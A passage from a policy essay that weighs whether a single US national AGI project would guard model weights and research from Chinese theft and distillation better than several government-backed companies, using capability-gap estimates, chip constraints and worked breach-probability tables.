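The evidence that these companies distilled American models is stronger than the evidence that their success depends on it. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and the agencies describe the tactics in detail, though SCSP warns that the counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show that the companies valued the answers, but they don't show how good the companies' models would have been without them.

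Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before three of the 12 were released. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March, according to the research organization Epoch AI, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The original R1 could have learned from older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, but not from these three. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, and the agencies may mean those versions.

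The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but do not say it directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development". A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength. Neither the embassy nor the spokesperson addressed particular accounts or models.

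In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The committees drew partly on the September advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent of it. They also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, neither of which outsiders can check.

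### How much distillation transfers

Distillation works. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that AI companies commonly use it in legitimate work. But nobody has shown how much of a leading Chinese model's ability came from American models' answers. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without those answers. Only the Chinese companies could do this, and none seems to have published such a comparison.

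Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gives some indication of how far rivals could get without spying on the project. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and the two models are close on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests. But when British and American government testers asked K3 to turn known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

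The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. A model trained on another model's outputs learns best what those outputs show. American developers try to block many hacking requests, so Moonshot may have collected few good examples. The evidence is thin, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that K3's score comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

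The timing also counts against the strongest claims about distillation. According to SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Most of that drop came before the alleged campaigns began. By November 2025, after a year of alleged copying, the gap had grown to about 9 points. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP concludes that test scores cannot show how much of Chinese companies' progress came from copying.

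Other analysts give the Chinese companies more credit. Bloomberg Intelligence describes the Chinese approach as leaner and more efficient than the American one, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, its April report on Chinese efforts to acquire AI, even the House Select Committee on China wrote that Beijing has some of the best AI engineering talent in the world. None of these assessments estimates what percentage of China's progress comes from copying. Distillation probably helps Chinese companies follow American ones more cheaply and quickly, but they would probably still be following without it.

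### Papers, open models, hiring and discovery

A national project could stop publishing its research, but much of the world's AI research comes from elsewhere. China leads the world in AI publications and produces 41% of top papers, according to Caixin Global (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's annual review. Chinese developers could still build on that work.

Rivals can also study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of the 18 models on Moonshot's list, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. A national project that absorbed the American companies could stop them from releasing more open-weight models, but it could not recall the weights already published.

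Chinese companies have released many open-weight models too, which helps them learn from each other. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, doubts that China's most powerful models will remain freely downloadable. If they don't, American officials would find it harder to judge how close their rivals are.

Rivals can gain knowledge by hiring people that they couldn't get by downloading files. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists Chinese recruitment programmes such as Thousand Talents as a way to acquire people's specialized knowledge. A national project's classification rules would restrict its own staff more than people who had already left the companies.

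Of the ways rivals could catch up without spying, independent discovery is the hardest to prevent. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If 12 Chinese teams worked independently and each had a 10% chance of finding a particular method within a year, the chance that at least one would find it is 72%. The teams are not really independent, since they read the same papers and hire from each other. But they also try harder once an American product shows that something is possible, as OpenAI's o1 did for reasoning models.

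DeepSeek's R1 is the most disputed example. When it appeared, most American companies had not yet publicly matched OpenAI's reasoning models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. Even if DeepSeek trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, it could still have done original engineering.

### The present gap

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's tests included two sets of problems kept private so that developers could not train on them.

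Kimi K3 seemed to come closer. SCSP cites index scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5. Since late 2024 the leading models have gained about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap equals about four months of progress. Progress may be faster now, because Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that pace, 5 points would take two and a half months.

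The gap looks smaller still in percentages, but a percentage on a test does not translate directly into time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. If two models both solve the easy problems, a difference of a few points may consist entirely of hard problems that take many months to master.

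Even estimates in months depend on the method. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so a Chinese model seldom has the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the next better American model, comparing it with the next worse one, and fitting smooth curves to both countries' results give three different estimates.

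Forecasts changed quickly during 2026. In July, analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

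Comparisons of released models suggest that rivals trail American companies by roughly three to nine months in late 2026, with large differences between skills. But American companies sometimes hold back stronger models. Anthropic, for example, judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, in September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee. The committees concluded that a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

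### Chips limit what a thief can do

A rival that steals a model still needs computers to run it. A model the size of K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would fill the memory of 20 chips with 140 gigabytes each if every weight took one byte. Running it would take somewhat more chips, so a thief with a few dozen could study the model or use it against a few targets. Running thousands of copies to do AI research, as Aschenbrenner fears, would take far more. A rival with a tenth of the project's computing power could run about a tenth as many copies, and would have less computing power left for experiments.

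China seems to have much less computing power than the United States, though probably nobody outside the Chinese government knows the total. Feith testified to the House Intelligence Committee that America's leading AI chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He also cited estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei, a Chinese technology company, may produce only about 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He did not explain how the institute arrived at those estimates.

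The estimate covers one company's production in one year, so it does not mean China has only 1 to 2% of America's computing power. Chinese developers also use other suppliers' chips, including foreign chips they already own or rent in overseas data centers. The House Select Committee on China found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips and smuggles in restricted ones. A December commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress the company had broken no trade laws.

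Even $10 billion is less than 2% of the nearly $600 billion the United States was expected to invest in AI in 2026, though the larger figure also covers buildings and other equipment. So for now, a shortage of chips probably limits what China could do with a stolen model more than it limits its ability to build a good one. That limit depends on export controls and chip factories, and the United States could maintain it with or without a national project. It would weaken if China learned to make more chips, or if Washington let Chinese companies buy or rent more American ones.

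### What a national project would change

A national project could stop rivals from distilling its best models by letting only its own staff and a few trusted agencies use them, but it would then lose the income from selling them. Lohn notes that American AI companies' business models often depend on giving access to their models at an extreme scale. With little to sell, the project would struggle to attract the private investors that Harris and Harris are counting on. The public would also lose the use of the best models for science, medicine, ordinary work and defending computer systems against attack.

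If the project sold its best model to the public, it would face much the same problem that companies face now. It could check customers' identities, limit how much each could ask and cut off suspicious accounts, but private companies could do the same. The September advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened Chinese firms with sanctions, which the government could impose without a national project. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan would frighten China's AI developers.

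Selling an older model is a compromise. Suppose the project released each model six months after finishing it, and a rival took three months to collect its answers and train on them. A rival relying on distillation alone would then be about nine months behind. The project would still earn some money, but less than by selling its newest model.

One advantage of a merger is that a single project could hold back a dangerous ability across the whole American industry. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its American competitors could still sell their own models. Zhipu may have built its hacking model through its own research, or by learning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, which the agencies say it distilled. The government could also hold back an ability by regulating separate companies, though it would have to enforce the rule on each of them. Neither arrangement would stop Zhipu's own research.

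### How much of a lead secrecy could preserve

The present gap of three to nine months has persisted despite weak security, widespread distillation and whatever spies have already taken. If other conditions stay the same, stopping theft should therefore preserve at least that gap, and widen it if stolen secrets have been helping China a great deal. But the increase might be small, because a project that stopped only theft would leave rivals other ways to catch up.

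If the project also kept its best models from outside users, its lead could grow to about a year. The largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, 14 months, gives a rough upper limit, though Chinese developers are more capable now than they were then. A year is at the bottom of the range Aschenbrenner considers reasonable for making AI safe, and strict security could use up much of that year by slowing research.

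A lead of several years would need something besides secrecy, most likely a lasting advantage in chips. That advantage could grow once AI does most of the research, because the side with more chips could run more AI researchers. Even a lead of a few months might then mean a much larger difference in ability than it does today.

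## Is one government project safer than several well-protected companies?

The case for a national project depends on how much more theft it would prevent than the realistic alternative, which is several companies that the government helps, pays or compels to protect themselves. Comparing the project with the companies as they are now would be unfair, because the state can give private sites most of the protection it would give its own.

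### What a merger would improve

In a Forethought study published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think that merging several projects into one would make theft harder if nothing else changed. A merger would shrink the "attack surface", meaning all the places where an attacker might get in, because it would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project could also spend more on security than any one company, and would probably get the government's best protection.

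For example, one commenter on an online version of the study pointed out that three companies use three somewhat different sets of software libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on), and someone has to check each set. A merged project with the same total resources could have all its specialists check a single set.

Centralization would help counterintelligence less, since agents can also warn private companies about foreign recruiters. Sharing the details would be easier if everyone at the project had a clearance, but the government can also clear people at private companies.

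A similar point applies to vetting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, with the American national security community in charge of physical, cyber and personnel security. It warns that some security measures might be discriminatory if a private company adopted them without a government mandate. That is a good reason for a mandate, but it could also cover separate companies.

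A national project could improve its security without an American competitor overtaking it. This would remove the commercial pressure that Aschenbrenner calls a tragedy of the commons, but not all pressure to hurry. Groves had no commercial competitor, yet he knowingly took risks with people to get the bomb sooner. Davidson and Hadshar add that if the government merged the companies to beat China, slowing down might become politically harder, even with a larger lead.

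### What a merger could make worse

A merged project might not have fewer staff. In Hadshar's example, the government merges three companies of 100 employees each, then expands the project to 1,000 people to win a race. At the theft rate assumed earlier, one employee in 10,000 each year, the five-year chance of at least one theft would rise from 14% to 39%. Aschenbrenner's plan for a core team of a few hundred avoids this problem, but only if managers keep the team small when money is plentiful.

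A single breach could also expose more, unless strict compartments replaced the walls that now separate the companies.

Poor management is another danger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralize, but warns that an insufficiently cautious and secure project might damage national security more than the current arrangement does. A national project would make every American AGI secret depend on one security chief, so a bad one could endanger all of them rather than just one company's.

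### How China might react

A merger might also provoke China to try harder to steal the weights. Davidson and Hadshar think attacks could be more serious and come earlier, which would leave less time to build defences. They therefore find it unclear whether a merger would make theft by China less likely.

A critic in the discussion objected that the comparison was between projects at different stages. A more capable model is more tempting to steal, whoever owns it. If a national project and a company have equally capable models, a thief has as much to gain from either, and the national project is better protected.

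Davidson replied that if Washington pooled all its resources to build AGI as fast as possible, Beijing would try much harder to steal the weights than if private companies had reached the same capabilities. Hadshar agreed, arguing that China would see a merger as evidence that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States wants to dominate. The critic found this plausible but noted that the argument depends on China reacting to American behaviour, not on the stolen model being worth more. Davidson and Hadshar then changed "incentive" to "motivation" in their text.

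Their argument is strongest if Chan is right that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, because a merger might then persuade them to make it one. It is weaker if Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated every leading American company, since Beijing would then have less room to increase its effort. The United States has also already sent part of the signal. Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But a forced merger would be a far more convincing signal because it would be so expensive and disruptive.

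If a surge did come, it could raise the threat from grade 4 to grade 5 on RAND's scale. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that China might also merge its own AI companies, perhaps more quickly and efficiently than the United States, or try to slow American work by blockading Taiwan.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that a state has less to fear from losing the race to AGI if it can steal the winner's model soon afterwards. Making theft difficult makes losing worse, which gives the state more reason to race. This would apply to well-protected companies as much as to a national project.

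### The dispute over the weakest link

One critic did not believe that several projects could be anywhere near as secure as one, because together they would be only as secure as the weakest. More projects would also mean more people who could leak secrets or turn out to be spies.

Hadshar accepted that a single project would probably be better protected, but argued that several projects only need to be secure enough, given the danger and how much risk people will tolerate. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe SL5, and asked why it would be able to do this for only one.

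Nobody in the discussion gave her a detailed answer. Her estimate remains a personal judgment, and she and Davidson say in the study that they are not security experts. Money is probably not the main obstacle for companies that invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Specialists may be harder to find than money, because five sites need five sets of guards, auditors and attack teams.

Each project also has to be more secure as the number of projects grows. Five projects that each had an independent 5% yearly risk of theft would together have a 23% chance of at least one theft a year. A country willing to accept only a 5% risk overall would have to get each project's risk down to about 1%.

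Another commenter supposed that an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the attacker would have to divide its effort, so its chance against each might fall to 33%. It would then have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one.

The commenter admitted making up these numbers, and the result depends on the 33%. If a third of the effort produced a third as many equally good attempts, the chance of theft from each project would be 21%, and the chance of at least one theft would still be 50%, the same as for a single project. In practice, three targets probably help the attacker, because a state can reuse tools and concentrate on whichever project looks weakest.

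The two researchers object to centralizing mainly because they think it would put too much power in too few hands and make a coup or permanent dictatorship more likely. Their tentative best guess is that a merger would be bad overall. In a later comment, one of them thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### A worked comparison

Nobody knows the real chance of a breach, so the table uses invented figures to show how the comparison works. The calculation assumes breaches at different companies are independent and a rival needs to steal only one good model. Doubling the attack rate means the government project faces two attempts a year, each with the original chance of success.

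| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a breach per attempt | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 30% | 66% |
| One project | 30% | 30% |
| One project, attack rate doubled | 30% | 51% |
| Three companies with better protection | 10% | 27% |
| One project with the same better protection | 10% | 10% |
| The same project, attack rate doubled | 10% | 19% |

With equal protection, one project is much less likely to lose a model than three companies together. The rate of attacks on the project would have to triple before the risks were equal.

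The companies together can still be safer than the project if each is better protected. To match a project with a 30% yearly risk, three companies would each need a yearly risk of about 11%. Two companies would need 16% each, and five would need 7%. If the merger doubled the attack rate on the project, three companies could match it with a risk of 21% each.

Comparing 27% with 30% is unfair because it assumes better security for the companies but not for the project. A government that can cut the risk at each of three companies to 10% should be able to do the same for its own project. It might not manage this at first, because the companies could start improving their existing sites immediately, while a project would first have to merge the companies and move their staff, which would create openings for spies. But anyone who prefers several companies on security grounds has to explain why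 each would be better protected than the project, or why theft from one company would do less harm than theft from the project.

The pass mark suggested earlier was an 80% chance of preventing theft for two years. One project would meet it with a yearly theft risk of about 11%, but three companies would each need a yearly risk below 4%.

### Shared weaknesses and unequal companies

AI companies buy the same chips, rent space from the same cloud providers and use much of the same software, so their breaches would not be fully independent and their combined risk would be closer to that of a single project. Suppose three companies each have a 30% chance of losing their models in a given year, including a 20% chance of an attack that breaches all three at once, such as an altered chip. The chance of at least one breach is then 46%, compared with 66% if the breaches were independent. But the chance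 that all three lose their models in the same year rises from about 3% to 20%.

The companies also differ in how well they protect themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The critic's point about the weakest link matters most here. If three companies have yearly breach risks of 5%, 10% and 40%, the chance of at least one breach is 49%. Making the best company perfectly secure would reduce that only to 46%, while bringing the worst one down to 10% would reduce it to 23%. A minimum standard for every company would therefore reduce the risk far more than extra help for the most careful one.

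But a theft does less damage if the company has fallen behind. Suppose the best American company is 12 months ahead of China, and two others are 9 and 6 months ahead. China would gain 12 months by stealing from the leader but only 6 by stealing from the third company. If each company has a 10% yearly risk of theft, the average loss is about 2.5 months a year, compared with 3.3 if all three were 12 months ahead. To do better than the unequal companies, a government project with a 12-month lead would have to keep its yearly risk below 21%, rather than the 27% that would be enough if the companies were equal. If China is now three to nine months behind the United States, an American company six months behind the leader may not have a model worth a top-priority operation to steal.

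Whether a merger is safer depends largely on who the thief is. A terrorist group seeking help with a weapon could use even the third-best model, so every company's security matters against that danger. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which is among the most capable and would have an especially strong motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. It adds that some insiders might release weights because they believe in open access. A merger could reduce the number of people able to do this, and the case for merging is stronger against this danger than against Chinese espionage.

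The calculation is different for research ideas. If three companies each held a third of the country's algorithmic insights, with no overlap, and each had a 30% chance of losing its share, the average loss would be 30% of the insights. That is the same as for a single project with a 30% chance of losing everything, so the companies would need only slightly better protection than the project to lose less on average. Merging them would replace frequent partial losses with rarer total ones. In practice the companies' ideas overlap, because researchers change jobs and often discover the same things, so the actual risk is somewhere between this case and the one for weights.

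### Protection without a merger

In July 2026, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, presented the House Intelligence Committee with a plan for protecting separate companies. He wants a lasting "security compact" between the government and the leading AI companies. The government would share classified warnings, help vet staff, investigate suspected spies and respond quickly to incidents. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for controlling privileged access, monitoring their systems, checking suppliers and contractors, and dealing with breaches.

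Feith would extend a lighter version to start-ups, since a small company can become a target as soon as its prototype works. The intelligence agencies would try to identify such companies before China did, then offer them a named contact and voluntary security checks. Stricter duties would apply only to companies that received classified information or sensitive contracts. Even if the government merged today's leading companies into a national project, it would need a similar program for start-ups, because the project would not cover a start-up that made the next important discovery.

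Feith does not say what would happen under the compact to a company that failed to meet the standards, who would judge compliance, or which of RAND's security levels the companies should reach. Classified warnings would have helped Google in Ding's case only if American intelligence had noticed his recruiter.

A further step would be for companies to share secure sites. *AI Security Priorities* suggests starting with the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which already protect nuclear secrets and materials. Several companies could train models on guarded government land while keeping their weights and research separate. Sharing fences, guards and specialists would remove much of the duplication that a merger is meant to eliminate. The companies would also share any weakness in the site, such as a corrupt guard or a flaw in the common network.

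The same agenda proposes that government hackers test the companies' defences with methods no private firm could copy. It also proposes helping AI companies get facility clearances, which are government permits to handle classified work at a company's own site. Without one, a company can't bid for classified contracts or receive some of the intelligence that would help it defend itself.

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. Several of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments and could profit if anyone adopted the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had reviewers without such interests check it. RAND's earlier work is also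 consistent with the claim that SL5 requires state help, but it is not fully independent because some of the same people were involved.

The paper admits that government partnerships have usually worked under different conditions, where the government was often the main developer of the technology and could build in security from the start. AI companies developed their systems before the government got involved, and any partnership would have to last for years through changes of president, budget and market conditions. A national project would also depend on political support, but if Congress cut a partnership programme, the private companies could at least keep working, with weaker protection.

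A compromise between one project and several would centralize only part of the work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a single project could run safety tests and carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt its models and sell access to them. This would limit the project's power over the economy. The effect on security would depend on whether the companies adapted the models inside the project's own data center or received copies of the weights, because each company with a copy would be another target for thieves.

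### Would companies accept the costs?

Companies already accept some of these security measures, such as OpenAI's stricter vetting. But the leading companies were still at roughly SL3 in 2026, two years after RAND published its scale of security levels. If a company that makes SL3 a priority can reach it in about a year, voluntary progress has been slow.

The reason is partly economic. Each extra layer of protection costs more than the one before, and most of the benefit goes to the country instead of the company. Suppose stronger security would cost a company $5 billion and reduce the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion and the country as a whole $100 billion, the security is worth $2 billion to the company and $20 billion to the country. The company would not pay for it, even though the country would gain four times the cost. The company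 would adopt it if it received a subsidy of a little over $3 billion, or if a law required the same security of all its competitors as well.

Anthropic has chosen not to commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations, which fits this account. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of those recommendations had been unilateral commitments in an earlier version of the company's safety policy. The version in force since July 2026 keeps the section of industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These changes concern safety in general, so they are only indirect evidence about security against spies. Still, if a company that has made safety central to its reputation won't accept such burdens alone, less cautious companies probably won't either.

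Federal policy still relies mostly on companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells agencies to rapidly develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also makes the theft of American intellectual property a national security concern. But it expressly does not create mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies would give the government early access to their models voluntarily, under terms that cover cybersecurity and insider risk.

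In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might expose careless security, but a company can pass an audit of its own controls and still be far below SL5.

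The government can compel companies without owning them. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked export control powers and told Anthropic that it could not provide its most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. However, restricting who can use a model is simpler than ordering a company to rebuild its data centers.

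The Defense Production Act may give the government a stronger power, since it lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government might use the act to take up so much of the available computing power that nobody outside a national project could train a leading model. She notes that lawyers dispute how far the government could go without Congress or the courts. If it could use the act to force what amounts to a merger, it could probably also use contracts under the act to make separate companies meet a security standard.

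Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to comply with strict standards if the alternative is losing an enormous market, but they warn that compliance may be hard to audit. Government ownership wouldn't solve that problem, since OPM reportedly failed to act on years of warnings from its own inspector general. A regulator could fine a private company for ignoring such a warning, or bar it from training its next model until it fixed the fault. The managers of a national project, however, would answer to the same government that wanted the model finished quickly.
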